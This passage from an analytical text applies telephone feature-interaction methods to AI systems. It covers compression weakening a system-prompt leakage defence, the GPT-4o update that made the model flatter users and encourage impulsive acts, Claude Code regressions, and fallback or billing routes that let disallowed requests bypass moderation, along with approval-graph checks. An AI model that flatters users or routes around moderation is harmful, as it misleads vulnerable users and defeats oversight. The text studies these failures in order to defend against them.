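Developers of these methods had tested them mainly on single tasks, such as answering a question or writing code, and found little loss of quality. Those tests could not show that one instruction was disappearing faster than another. This is a cancellation because the defence works until the compression is added. One could also reasonably blame the compression method alone, since it is meant to save memory without changing what the model does.

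The proposed repair is to compress each part equally. If the defence has *n*_X tokens and the directive *n*_Y, the software keeps *b*_X and *b*_Y of them so that

*b*_X / *n*_X = *b*_Y / *n*_Y.

If there were room for 150 tokens, it would keep 50 tokens of a 100-token defence and 100 of a 200-token directive. This improved StreamingLLM by about 0.2 on a score that combines obedience to the directive with reduced leakage. The other four methods gained less than 0.05, partly because keeping the right number of tokens doesn't help much if a method keeps the wrong ones.

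The experiment used small models, and the leaked text was only a system prompt. But the fault would be hard for a product team to find, because the application's log still contains the full system prompt after cache compression, even though the model is working from only part of it. A rule lost in compaction is easier to notice because an engineer can read the summary and see that it is missing.

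### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A developer can also alter a model's policy in several places at once. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI regarded this as a possible safety problem, especially for people who relied on ChatGPT emotionally. The company changed the system prompt on April 27 to reduce the harm and began withdrawing the update the next day.

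OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a *reward signal*, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

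Suppose, for example, that the main signal takes 3 points off a flattering answer, and each of three changes shifts the total by 1.2 points in favour of flattery. With one change, a flattering answer still loses 1.8 points, and with two it loses 0.6. With all three it gains 0.6, so training starts to encourage flattery. This is a three-way interaction, because testing the changes one at a time or in pairs would not reveal the reversal.

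Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harms by malicious users, and no pre-release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

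The user trial was a particularly weak check on the new reward signal because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating the reward signal used. If people tend to approve of flattery, the training would encourage it, and it would look like an improvement in the trial.

That reward signal might explain the failure without any interaction between the changes. In its first account, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not describe a combination of changes. OpenAI calls its longer account an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the changes. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with each change left out and compare how sycophantic they are. With a gateway, an engineer can switch off one component and resend a request in seconds,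 but training changes end up in a single model, so removing one means training the model again.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also announced changes to both training and system prompts. Changing both is sensible, but it means OpenAI again has to test them together.

### Three changes to Claude Code

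Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, its programming agent, to three overlapping changes in spring 2026. The changes lowered the quality of the agent's work but did not remove a safeguard. Still, Fortune (2026) reported warnings from security professionals that the resulting code could be dangerously poor.

| Change | Purpose | In effect | Problem |
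|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Shorter waits and less use of customers' quotas | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster, cheaper resumption | March 26 to April 10 | A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful |
| System prompt instruction to write less | Shorter answers from Opus 4.7, a wordy model | April 16 to April 20 | One evaluation fell by 3% |

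All three changes had passed Anthropic's tests. Medium effort scored only slightly lower than high effort in internal evaluations and was much faster. The change to old reasoning passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic staff. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of testing the new instruction. It saw the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one by one and used a broader set of evaluations.

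Most of this can be explained without an interaction. Lower effort was a poor trade-off, and the clearing of old reasoning was a bug that would have caused trouble by itself. The instruction to write less took effect after Anthropic had dealt with the other two problems. It is the best candidate for an interaction, since Anthropic says it hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which it doesn't identify. Together, the three problems looked like one broad decline because they affected different models and users at different times.

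The bug did interact with other components. Because old reasoning was discarded, Claude Code could no longer reuse stored text from earlier in a conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their quotas unusually fast. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff did not notice it even when they tested the version customers had. An engineer who removed the display change would have seen the bug appear and might have blamed the wrong component.

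## Inspecting pairs of components for conflicts

A quick way to look for feature interactions before release is to compare written descriptions of the components, two at a time. Telephone engineers listed what each feature responds to, what it changes and the conditions it relies on. Two features whose lists had nothing in common were unlikely to interact, so the engineers set those pairs aside and examined only the rest by hand. This first pass is called *filtering* (unrelated to content filtering).

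Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, describe filtering as one step in a procedure from P509, a European project whose partners included Deutsche Telekom, France Telecom and Telia. Staff first update the description of each service, then filter the combinations, analyse the remaining ones in detail and look for solutions. The project did not settle on a filtering method. Two of its suggestions relied on ordinary language and informal notation, which Kolberg and Magill considered error-prone, so they proposed a notation that needs only one line per service.

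### Six rules for telephone services

Each line names the party that triggers the service and gives the connection before and after it acts. Call forwarding is triggered by B, the person called:

(A, B) → (A, C).

A tried to reach B, and the network connects A to C. Originating call screening is triggered by A, the caller:

(A, B) → (A, Treat),

where Treat stands for an announcement or tone from the network.

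The notation leaves out a lot, including screening lists and time. As a result, it describes screening as blocking every call, and it gives call waiting the same description as automated callback, which redials a busy number once it is free. This simplicity lets a company write a service's one-line description before building it, and describe a competitor's service without seeing the code. Adding a service takes one new line and no changes to the existing ones.

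A program then compares two services in every arrangement of the parties, because the person who has role B in one service may have role C in the other. A pair involving three users and an announcement has up to 4! = 24 arrangements. An arrangement is prone to interaction if it matches any of six rules.

| Rule | What the program looks for | Example | Arrangements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same party triggers both services on the same connection | B has two kinds of forwarding | 54 |
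| 2 | Each service produces the connection that the other starts from | B forwards to C, and C forwards to B | 3 |
| 3 | One service diverts a call, and the other blocks the new connection | B forwards to C, and A's screening blocks C | 13 |
| 4 | One service returns a call, and the other blocks the returned call | B's phone rings A back, but B's screening blocks A | 5 |
| 5 | One service diverts a call, and the other returns it | B forwards to C, and C's phone rings A back | 7 |
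| 6 | One service returns a call, and the other diverts the returned call | B's phone rings A back, and A forwards to C | 13 |

Kolberg and Magill tried the rules on twelve widely used services, which form 66 pairs. After the program excluded impossible arrangements, 1,026 remained. The rules flagged 95 of them, or about 9%, and discarded no arrangement that contained an interaction. The program finished instantly.

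The filter saves less work than it appears to. Ten of the twelve services have B as the triggering party and start from the connection (A, B), so rule 1 flags all 45 pairs among them. An engineer would still have to check more than two-thirds of the 66 pairs. The filter mainly helps by identifying which arrangement of callers to examine within each pair.

The absence of missed interactions is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test used services whose interactions were already well known. Kolberg and Magill acknowledge that rules 4, 5 and 6 might seem aimed at automatic ringback and the alarm call, the only services in the test that triggered them. They defend the rules by arguing that future services, such as security services, may also return calls.

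All 95 flagged arrangements contained something that a user might object to, but users would not always agree that it was a problem. If B forwards a call to C and C's phone later rings A back, A may hear from a stranger, but if C is B's secretary, A may welcome the call. These cases look the same in the notation, so somebody who knows what customers want has to decide which arrangements are conflicts.

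### Contests and a study of email

Researchers compared their tools in a contest in 1998. *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000) explains that entrants had to use automated tools to find interactions between pairs of features in the written requirements. *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) reports that six teams entered, with five months to analyse ten features and about two weeks to add two more.

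The winning tool simulated phone calls and watched for violations of properties its makers had written down. Du Bousquet (1999), in *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking*, reports that it covered 78 configurations of one or two features and found 83 interactions. About three-quarters of these were valid, meaning the organisers also believed they existed. Du Bousquet counts 14 invalid interactions and 19 that the tool missed. These figures are slightly inconsistent, but however they are read, the tool found a little over three-quarters of the interactions the organisers recognised.

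Both kinds of error came mainly from the written properties. One feature, Teen Line, restricts outgoing calls during homework hours unless somebody enters a code. The team inferred that no call should cost the subscriber money during those hours, which the organisers had not intended, and reported a violation when a forwarded call did. The team also missed interactions with call waiting, because the method depends heavily on somebody noticing the assumptions behind each feature. For most features hanging up ends the call, but the descriptions didn't state this, so the team never wrote a property about it. With call waiting, hanging up can be a step in a conversation that continues.

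In *Second Feature Interaction Contest (Contest Instructions)*, Kolberg, Magill and colleagues (2000) encouraged entrants to look for interactions among three features as well as two. The contest's second phase added call transfer and group ringing. The contest attracted "several submissions" (Kolberg, Magill and colleagues, 2000, *Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)*). Its most influential result was that nobody found an interaction among three features that could not be traced to two of them. In *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email*, Calder and Miller (2003) cite the contest as evidence that such cases are extremely rare, so they checked only pairs.

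Calder and Miller were following up a study by Hall, who had examined ten common email features using intuition and simulation. Hall listed 27 interactions. For example, if a user forwards all mail to a colleague who is away and then writes to that colleague, the colleague's automatic reply goes to the user's address and is forwarded back to the colleague. Hall concluded that the most natural fixes for the interactions would mean revising nine of the ten features.

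Calder and Miller used a program to search every possible state of a small email system with up to two of five features switched on. It found eight interactions in five combinations of features, and Hall had already listed all five combinations. In three of them, the program found that the features also interacted when one person had both, whereas Hall had given only examples with two people. This is encouraging for inspection by people, at least in a system as familiar as email.

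By the early 2000s, many researchers regarded filtering as the most practical framework. Calder and colleagues reviewed many software engineering techniques and found little agreement among research teams, but thought filtering offered "a more coherent picture". They saw a growing acceptance that automated tools were suitable only for directing a thorough manual analysis. Only two of the seven filtering techniques in their survey had results on an industrial scale, and one had no experimental results. Telephone companies may have used filtering more than this suggests, since competition made them reluctant to discuss their methods.

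### Comparing the instructions in a system prompt

An AI agent's system prompt is a natural candidate for this kind of inspection because several teams may have added to it. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examined the system prompts of three programming agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The prompts ranged from 245 to 1,490 lines.

Mason divided the longest prompt, Claude Code's, into 56 blocks. Each block was labeled with its subject, its level of authority and whether it commands, forbids, advises or informs. Mason then used five rules to check pairs of blocks for problems, such as a command that conflicts with a prohibition. Checking every combination would have taken 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 comparisons, but a filter cut this to between 100 and 200, partly by skipping pairs on unrelated subjects, which were unlikely to contradict each other. The 15,680 figure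 counts each pair twice and includes each block paired with itself. Without these, there are 7,700 comparisons, so the filter still removed at least 97%.

The analysis produced 21 conflicts.

| Kind of conflict | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | A general rule to always use the task-list tool, and a rule never to use it when committing code |
| Same rule in several places | 13 | Three slightly different instructions to read a file before editing it |
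| Unclear priority | 2 | Advice to run tools in parallel, and a fixed order of steps for committing code |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | A planning mode that restricts the editing tools, and a rule against editing files from the command line |

Only four of the 21 are contradictions, and all four concern the same task-list tool. A model might sensibly read the ban as an exception to the general rule, as a person would. Mason analysed the text but did not test what the agent does with it. The 13 repeated rules are consistent now but could contradict each other if somebody edits one copy and forgets the others.

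Mason judges that an ordinary program could have detected 20 of the 21 conflicts without a language model. But such a program would rely on the labels, and labelling 56 blocks correctly requires someone to understand the prompt. Mason also labelled the conflicts by hand, and the same 21 serve as both the result and the answer key, so there is no independent measure of how many conflicts the rules miss or how many they report wrongly.

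Rules can find only the kinds of conflict that somebody has thought of. Mason therefore ran a second, looser search, asking a series of language models to read each prompt and note anything interesting. He gave each model the earlier findings and told it to explore something new. The models produced 152 findings: 116 for Claude Code, 15 for Codex CLI and 21 for Gemini CLI. The recorded fees totaled 27 cents, excluding one model's pass, which Mason's subscription covered.

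In October 2026, after an outside review, Mason corrected several statements about this search. The first version of the paper had presented human review as a safeguard against invented findings, but Mason had not recorded a verdict on each one, so nobody can tell what share of the 152 findings are real. The models could not confirm one another's findings either, because they were instructed not to repeat any.

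Mason had also applied the stopping rule unevenly. The search of Claude Code's prompt ended after three models in a row advised against continuing, but the other two searches ended the first time a model did. This probably affected the counts, because the Claude Code search had 94 findings when a model first advised stopping, and the next two models added 22 more. The counts for Codex CLI and Gemini CLI could therefore be too low, so they are a poor basis for comparing the three products.

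One finding closely resembles a telephone interaction. Gemini CLI has a tool that saves a user's preferences. During compaction, a separate prompt instructs a model to write a summary in a fixed format and describes that summary as the agent's only memory from then on. The format has no field for saved preferences, so Mason concludes that the summary is bound to lose them, even though each part works on its own.

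The finding is plausible but less certain than Mason suggests. The paper treats a bug report and Google's repair as independent confirmation, but both concerned an infinite loop in the summarising process, not lost preferences, and the repair did not add the missing field. Users lose their saved preferences only if the program doesn't reload them from somewhere else, which can't be determined from the prompt alone. A quick experiment would be to save a preference, force a summary and check whether the agent still follows the preference.

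The method is cheap enough to use routinely. Across 49 recorded sessions, Claude Code's prompt kept the same structure within each version, and only details such as the date and working directory changed. A developer could therefore repeat the comparison once per release. A person would still need to check each finding, which would cost far more than 27 cents.

### Conflicts between defences inside a model

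Comparing what two components change can also help predict conflicts between protections that developers train into a model. In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024) look at defences that reduce one risk but raise another. For example, training a model to resist deliberately altered inputs can make it easier for an outsider to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

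Duddu and colleagues conjecture that many of these conflicts arise from overfitting and memorisation, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. If so, a developer can consider how each defence affects overfitting and memorisation, then first test the combinations whose effects suggest a conflict. Duddu and colleagues used this reasoning to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments supported both predictions. This is stronger evidence for the conjecture than explaining known interactions would be, but two predictions are a small sample.

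### The example stack, pair by pair

The method is easy to try on the example stack. The two models, A and B, play the part of the basic telephone service, and every request goes to A unless a component diverts it. The moderation layer M, the rate limiter L, the fallback F and the billing gate G are the features. With U for the user, their descriptions might look like this:

| Component | Acts on | Change | Takes for granted |
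|---|---|---|---|
| M | Disallowed requests on their way to A, and A's answers to them | (U, A) → (U, refusal) | Only A answers users |
| L | Requests to A above two a minute | (U, A) → (U, rejection) | Users can wait |
| F | Requests that L has rejected | (U, rejection) → (U, B) | B may answer anything that users send to A |
| G | Requests from accounts with no quota left | (U, A) → (U, B) | B may answer anything that users send to A |

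Four components form six pairs. The filter can discard F with M and F with G, because F acts only on L's rejections and neither pair includes L. A person then examines the other four pairs.

| Pair | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| G and M | G sends some requests to B, where M does not check them | Cancellation |
| L and M | L rejects some requests before M can check them | Harmless, because a rejected request gets no answer |
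| L and F | B answers the requests that L rejects | Intended |
| L and G | G sends some requests to B that L would otherwise count | Harmless |

The inspection immediately reveals the conflict between billing and moderation. M's design relies on only A answering users, which is no longer true with G in place. The reviewer can see this only if the description is accurate. If M's entry read only "screens users' requests", which was true before anyone added G, the reviewer could easily miss the conflict.

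A reviewer who inspects only pairs would also approve a stack of a rate limiter (L), a fallback (F) and a moderation component (M), even though the stack answers disallowed requests whenever the user has exceeded the rate limit. Each pair behaves as intended. With only L and M, the rejected request goes unanswered. With only F and M, nothing is diverted, because F responds only to L. With only L and F, there is no moderation to undo. If F also responded to refusals, the reviewer would find the conflict by inspecting F and M.

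This result seems to contradict *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection*, in which Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini prove that checking pairs is enough. They treat each feature as a condition and an action. Two features interact if, in some state where both could act, one prevents the other from acting or the order in which they act changes the outcome. Under this definition, every interaction among three features includes an interaction between two of them.

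In one example, a metro train has three features. One raises an alarm when it detects smoke, another brakes a moving train when there is an alarm, and a third disables the emergency brake in tunnels. The braking and tunnel features conflict whenever a moving train is in a tunnel with the alarm on, whatever raised the alarm. Checking those two features in every such state reveals the problem without including the smoke detector, even though smoke in a tunnel seems to create a conflict among all three.

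Fantechi and colleagues discuss a case with the same form as the trio in the example stack. M acts on requests that are on their way to A, L takes requests off that path, and F acts on requests that are no longer on it. By their definition, L and M are the interacting pair, because L prevents M from checking the request. So the proof holds for the example stack, and the table above includes that pair. The reviewer still approved it, for a good reason that stopped being true once F was present. The proof guarantees that some pair will show an interaction, but not that the interaction will look dangerous when only those two components are examined.

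A reviewer can partly make up for this by recording why each pair is harmless. Whoever adds F later can then compare F's entry with the recorded assumption that "a rejected request gets no answer" and see the conflict. This amounts to checking three components at once, and it adds only one line for each approved pair. It works only if reviewers write their reasons down. The team that won the 1998 contest missed interactions because nobody had spelled out something that seemed obvious.

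The proof doesn't cover some conflicts. Fantechi and colleagues mention shared resources such as memory, where any two of three features may fit when all three don't. A model's context window is one such resource. They also accept that three actions could be incompatible only when all three are combined, but note that the 2000 contest produced no example. The three-way conflict among Anthropic's fallback credit, forced output formats and server tools is now an example, so AI developers shouldn't rely on the telephone-era finding that such cases are extremely rare.

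Pair inspection can also miss conflicts that depend on timing. In a notation without time, like Kolberg and Magill's, a moderation check that finishes before an agent acts would have the same description as one that finishes after the agent has cancelled a customer's order. Adding a column for when each component acts would solve this with little extra work.

The language model is much harder to describe. An entry such as "reads the prompt and refuses disallowed requests" fits both Llama 3 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet when An and colleagues added harmless documents to the prompt, the number of unsafe answers rose a lot for Llama but hardly changed for Claude. Inspection can identify the retriever and the model as a pair worth testing, but it can't predict the result. It would also flag every other component that adds, removes or rewrites part of the prompt, so it would rule out few pairs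 that include the model.

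## Formal models of combined components

People who inspect written descriptions have to work out in their heads what the components would do together, so most inspections stop at pairs. With a formal model, engineers describe each component in a logic or as a simple state machine, and a program combines the descriptions and searches for conflicts. The program can handle three or more components at once, so it can find the conflict among the rate limiter L, the fallback F and the moderation layer M, even though each pair looks harmless.

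### Three formal approaches

Calder and colleagues divide the telephone-era research into three approaches, according to what the engineers write down.

In the properties-only approach, engineers state in a formal logic what each feature must do, and a program looks for contradictions. For example, call screening and call forwarding contradict each other when a busy line forwards calls to a number that the caller has screened. Engineers don't have to describe how the telephone exchange works, but the program finds only conflicts between requirements they have written down.

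The behaviour-only approach describes each feature as a *state machine*, a list of the states it can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A program combines the machines and checks for faults that would be bad in any system. In a *deadlock*, each component waits for another, so nothing more can happen. *Non-determinism* means that the same event can have different outcomes and no rule decides between them. Call waiting and call forwarding on busy are non-deterministic when combined, because both respond to a call that arrives while the line is busy.

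Calder and colleagues think this approach may be better at finding interactions that nobody predicted, since it doesn't need a list of requirements for each feature. But it would miss the worst failures in the example stack, such as the small model B answering a disallowed request, because nothing gets stuck and every event has a single outcome.

In the combined approach, engineers describe both behaviour and properties, then check whether the combined machines still satisfy every property. This applies the formal definition of a feature interaction directly, and it suits safety properties best because engineers can state exactly what must never happen. The approach is also demanding, and of the ten such projects that Calder and colleagues list, they credit only one with full model checking, a search of every possible behaviour. Many of the others examined only a selection of behaviours.

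Writing a formal description is useful even before a program analyses it, because engineers must spell out their assumptions. The analysis itself had a weaker record. Calder (1998), in *What Use are Formal Design and Analysis Methods to Telecommunications Services?*, found little evidence that formal methods had uncovered previously unknown interactions, and noted that most analyses could handle only pairs. The later review still placed most published results at the proof-of-concept stage. Calder recommended modelling only the critical or poorly understood parts of a system, which is a realistic goal for a product stack.

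### Model checking and state explosion

A *model checker* is a program that checks a property in every state a model can reach. A state is a snapshot of everything the model records, such as who is talking to whom and which features are active. The program works as follows:

1. It starts from the model's initial states.
2. It works out every event that could happen next and the state that each event leads to.
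3. It checks the property in each new state.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds no new states.

If the property fails anywhere, the program prints a *trace*, the sequence of events that led to the failure. If it runs out of new states first, the property holds for every sequence of events in the model, however long, whereas ordinary testing covers only the sequences somebody tried.

The main difficulty is the number of states. Combining *k* components with *s* states each can produce up to *s*^*k* states. Two components with ten states each have up to 100 combined states, and ten such components have up to 10 billion. Calder and colleagues report that nearly every project that checked properties against behaviour ran into this problem, known as *state explosion*.

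Symmetry can reduce the number of cases. If three customers have the same features, the program can treat "A is calling B" and "B is calling C" as one case. Engineers can also leave out details that don't affect the property, but choosing the right level of detail is hard. A model with too little detail may not specify what a feature leaves unchanged, while too much detail can produce false alarms.

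### Features that change the base service

Separate proofs about the base service and each feature can be combined only if the features add behaviour without changing what was already there. Telephone features usually do change it.

*Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions* (Braithwaite and Atlee, 1994) models a call as a stack of state machines, with the basic telephone service at the bottom and the highest-priority feature at the top. Each message from outside enters at the top. A feature can pass the message down unchanged, consume it, or replace it with something else. It can also stop a lower machine from changing state and impose a different change.

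When someone calls a busy line, the basic phone service would treat the call as a failure, but call waiting intercepts the call before that happens and sets up a second call. The statement "a call to a busy line fails" is therefore true of the basic service but false once a customer has call waiting, so any proof that relied on it no longer holds.

According to Calder and colleagues, Velthuijsen was the first to describe this difficulty and suggested using *non-monotonic* logics, in which a new fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. For example, a person told that Tweety is a bird might conclude that Tweety can fly, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Most researchers kept to ordinary logic and developed special techniques to work around the problem.

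Hall's technique separates a feature's foreground behaviour, which is what the feature is meant to do, from its background behaviour, which is the ordinary service it runs on. A description of call screening might include the background statement that calls to busy lines fail. A simple check would then report a conflict with call waiting, although no customer would object to having both features. Hall's distinction lets engineers dismiss many such reports, because one feature's background conflicts only with the other's foreground.

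Anything a safety property relies on should count as foreground. In the example stack, the moderation layer M relies on the assumption that only the large model A answers users. This assumption looks like background, but the billing gate G exists partly to change it. An engineer who treated it as background could dismiss the conflict between G and M as spurious.

### Eight versions of the example stack

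M's guarantee is that no disallowed request gets an answer, and it assumes that every request reaches A. To test that assumption, suppose M is always on and L, F and G can each be on or off. That gives 2³ = 8 configurations. The model follows one request at a time and records four things:

- whether the request is harmless or disallowed (2 possibilities)
- whether the account has any quota left (2)
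- how many requests L has admitted in the current minute (0, 1 or 2)
- where the request is: just arrived, rejected by L, at M, at A, at B, refused by M, or answered (7)

There are at most 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 = 84 states, few enough to check by hand. The components follow these rules:

1. If G is on, it sends requests from accounts with no quota to B.
2. If L is on, it admits two of the remaining requests each minute and rejects the rest. The count returns to zero when a new minute begins.
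3. If F is on, it sends the requests that L has rejected to B.
4. M refuses disallowed requests and passes harmless ones to A.
5. A and B answer every request that reaches them.

The last rule is deliberately pessimistic, since real models decline some requests themselves, so that the result doesn't depend on the model policy of A or B.

| L | F | G | Does the guarantee hold? | How a disallowed request can get an answer |
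|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | Yes | |
| On | Off | Off | Yes | |
| Off | On | Off | Yes | |
| On | On | Off | No | L rejects it and F sends it to B |
| Off | Off | On | No | G sends it to B |
| On | Off | On | No | G sends it to B |
| Off | On | On | No | G sends it to B |
| On | On | On | No | Either way |

The guarantee fails in five configurations, but these failures have only two minimal causes, G alone and L together with F. A cause is minimal if switching off any component in it restores the guarantee. The other three failures all include G. The configuration with everything on contains both causes, so removing only G would leave the product unsafe.

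With G off, the shortest trace for L and F has three requests within one minute. Two harmless requests use up L's limit, and the third, which is disallowed, goes through F to B without reaching M. No shorter trace exists, because L sends the first two requests of any minute to M. The shortest trace for G is a single disallowed request from an account with no quota.

Moving M to the front of the stack fixes both failures. M then refuses each disallowed request before G or L can divert it, so the guarantee holds in all eight configurations. The drawback is that M also has to check requests that L will then reject.

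This repair depends on the third rule, under which F acts only on L's rejections. If F also sent M's refusals to B, F alone would break the guarantee, even with M at the entrance. If F instead sent refused requests back to the entrance, M would refuse them again and F would resend them forever. In this state, called a *livelock*, the system stays busy but makes no progress. The behaviour-only approach could find the livelock but not the unsafe answer.

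### What recent proofs of non-compositionality assume

*Safety is Non-Compositional*, the paper about agents whose harmless capabilities add up to a forbidden one, generalizes the minimal causes. It proves that a collection of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a *minimal unsafe set*, an unsafe set that would become safe if it lost any member. An engineer could list these sets once, which is hard in general, and then quickly check each new combination against the list. For the example stack with M in front of A, the list would contain only {G} and {L, F}.

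The theory assumes that agents never lose a capability, so adding a component can make a safe set unsafe but never an unsafe set safe. This holds for L, F and G as long as M stays where it is, but not for M. Under the pessimistic rule, A alone answers disallowed requests, and adding M prevents this. Moving M to the entrance would leave no unsafe sets, which can't happen if components only add capabilities. The theory therefore doesn't cover components that block things, and a product stack contains many of them.

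The paper also examined 900 records of AI agents using tools, from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of them, some step needed several earlier capabilities at once. For example, booking a flight might require both a price and a visa check. Rules that require several capabilities together are therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how often they lead to anything dangerous. The paper describes two more datasets that would test the result independently, but lists their results as pending.

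*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* proves that no list of approved agents can settle exactly which pairs are safe. For example, with numbered senders and receivers, sender 1 sends the number 1, and receiver 1 runs a dangerous program only if it gets a 1. Sender 2 and receiver 2 do the same with the number 2.

Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, so an exact list must include both. Sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so it must include them too. With all four on the list, sender 1 and receiver 1 count as a safe pair, although they are unsafe together. The agents are contrived, but the argument applies to any certificate that describes an agent by itself. A cautious list is still possible. Approving only senders would be safe, but it would exclude many harmless pairs.

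In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) extend the concern to networks of language models that read one another's output. They argue that small errors could grow over many exchanges even if every model behaves well by itself. This is plausible, but they offer a conceptual framework and leave experiments to future work.

### Learned models and missing specifications

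Every rule in the example stack is exact, so a request is either over the limit or it isn't. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, argue that machine-learned models lack a *specification*, a statement that determines whether an output is correct for any input. Developers often use machine learning because they can't write a specification. Nobody can define exactly what makes a good caption for a photograph, so developers collect examples and train a model to imitate them.

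Kästner and colleagues compare this with a program that prepares tax returns. One part calculates taxable income, another calculates deductions, and a third writes the return. If the return is wrong, an engineer can check each part against the tax rules and find the faulty one. Correcting that part should never make the return less accurate, although it may expose another existing error.

Their example of a learned system, which comes from a 2017 paper by Nushi and colleagues, writes captions for photographs. It also has three parts:

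1. A detector looks for 1,000 kinds of object in the photograph and gives each one a confidence score.
2. A language model writes 500 plausible sentences using the detected words, without seeing the photograph.
3. A ranker compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

The system captioned one photograph "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. The researchers corrected the detector's output by deleting "computer" and setting the score of every object in the photograph to 100%. The caption then got worse, describing a person wearing glasses and holding the teddy bear.

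Kästner and colleagues suspect that the correction put more emphasis on the glasses, whose score had been only 63%. The language model probably rated a person in glasses as more plausible than a teddy bear in glasses, so it added a person.

It can also be hard to decide which component is at fault. The system captioned another photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had reported a blender that wasn't there, but with low confidence. The language model had turned this into an odd sentence and ranked it only 108th of 500, but the ranker still chose it. An engineer could reasonably try to improve any of the three.

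This one photograph shows that correcting a component's output can make the whole system worse, so a company can't assume that a more accurate classifier or a better main model will make its product safer. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, and the researchers corrected the output by hand instead of training a better detector.

According to Kästner and colleagues, ordinary software isn't always as tidy as the tax program. Most of its specifications are informal and incomplete, and independently written parts still interfere. In one of their examples, a blog has one plugin that replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast and another that turns ":]" into a smiley face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag.

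They also note that learned models can have partial specifications. For example, a developer can require every caption to be short, even though nobody can define a good caption. Such requirements are a useful starting point for a formal model because they don't depend on judging the quality of the output.

### What a program can still prove

Routing, rate limits and billing remain ordinary software even when the system includes a language model. Engineers can model these parts exactly and assume that the language model might output anything. A property that holds under this assumption will still hold after the company replaces the language model.

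The eight-configuration analysis already treats A and B as if they would answer anything. With M at the entrance, the guarantee rests on two claims:

- M has passed every request that gets an answer.
- M passes no disallowed request.

A model checker can prove the first claim. The second is about a classifier's judgement, and only measurement can support it.

Modelling the language model in detail would not be practical. *Pandora's Toolbox* calculates that an agent whose context holds *L* entries, each a number from 0 to *B*, has up to (*B* + 3)^*L* possible contexts. With *n* agents, there are up to (*B* + 3)^(*Ln*) combinations. By similar arithmetic, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

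The paper also proves that a verifier that only observes an agent's choices may have to check every context, since a dangerous agent can differ from a safe one in just one of them. Even with access to the agent's full description, the worst cases probably have no fast solution.

Assuming that an agent's model may write anything means assuming that it may call any tool the agent has. The proof then covers only restrictions that other software enforces, such as an approval step outside the model. It does not cover a rule that exists only in the prompt, such as Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent.

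*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to agents built with four popular software frameworks. Its program reads the developer's code and draws a graph of model calls, tools and human approvals, with arrows showing which step can follow which. To check that a person approves every use of a sensitive tool, the program deletes the approval nodes and looks for any remaining path from the start to that tool. If it finds one, it prints the path.

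The same method works on the example stack. With M in front of A, deleting M leaves two paths from the user to an answer, one through G to B and one through L and F to B. If M is at the entrance instead, deleting it leaves no path. This is simpler than searching 84 states, and checks of this kind took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes. But the method doesn't count requests. If another component already limited each user to one request a minute, L would never reject anything, yet the method would still find the path through F.

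Agentproof can also check rules about order, for example that a human review must follow each draft of an email. In one workflow, it found a path that skipped the review, although none of ten random runs had taken that path. Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 test workflows themselves and deliberately included defects, so their results show that the program can find known kinds of fault but do not measure how common those faults are.

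The proof also assumes that the graph matches the workflow that runs. In the LangGraph framework, the program recognises a human approval by looking for the word "human" in a step's name. A model step called "humanize_text" could therefore count as an approval. If an agent can change its own workflow while running, developers have to repeat the check after each change.

*From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the language in which developers write routing rules. The accompanying software checks that every request has a destination and looks for conflicting rules. How much it can prove depends on the conditions in the rules.

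| Condition | Example | Can the software prove that two rules never conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact | The user has the developer role | Yes |
| Similarity to sample phrases | The request resembles "write code" | Yes, if certain assumptions about how the software measures similarity hold |
| Classifier's verdict | The request contains personal data | No, developers have to test examples |

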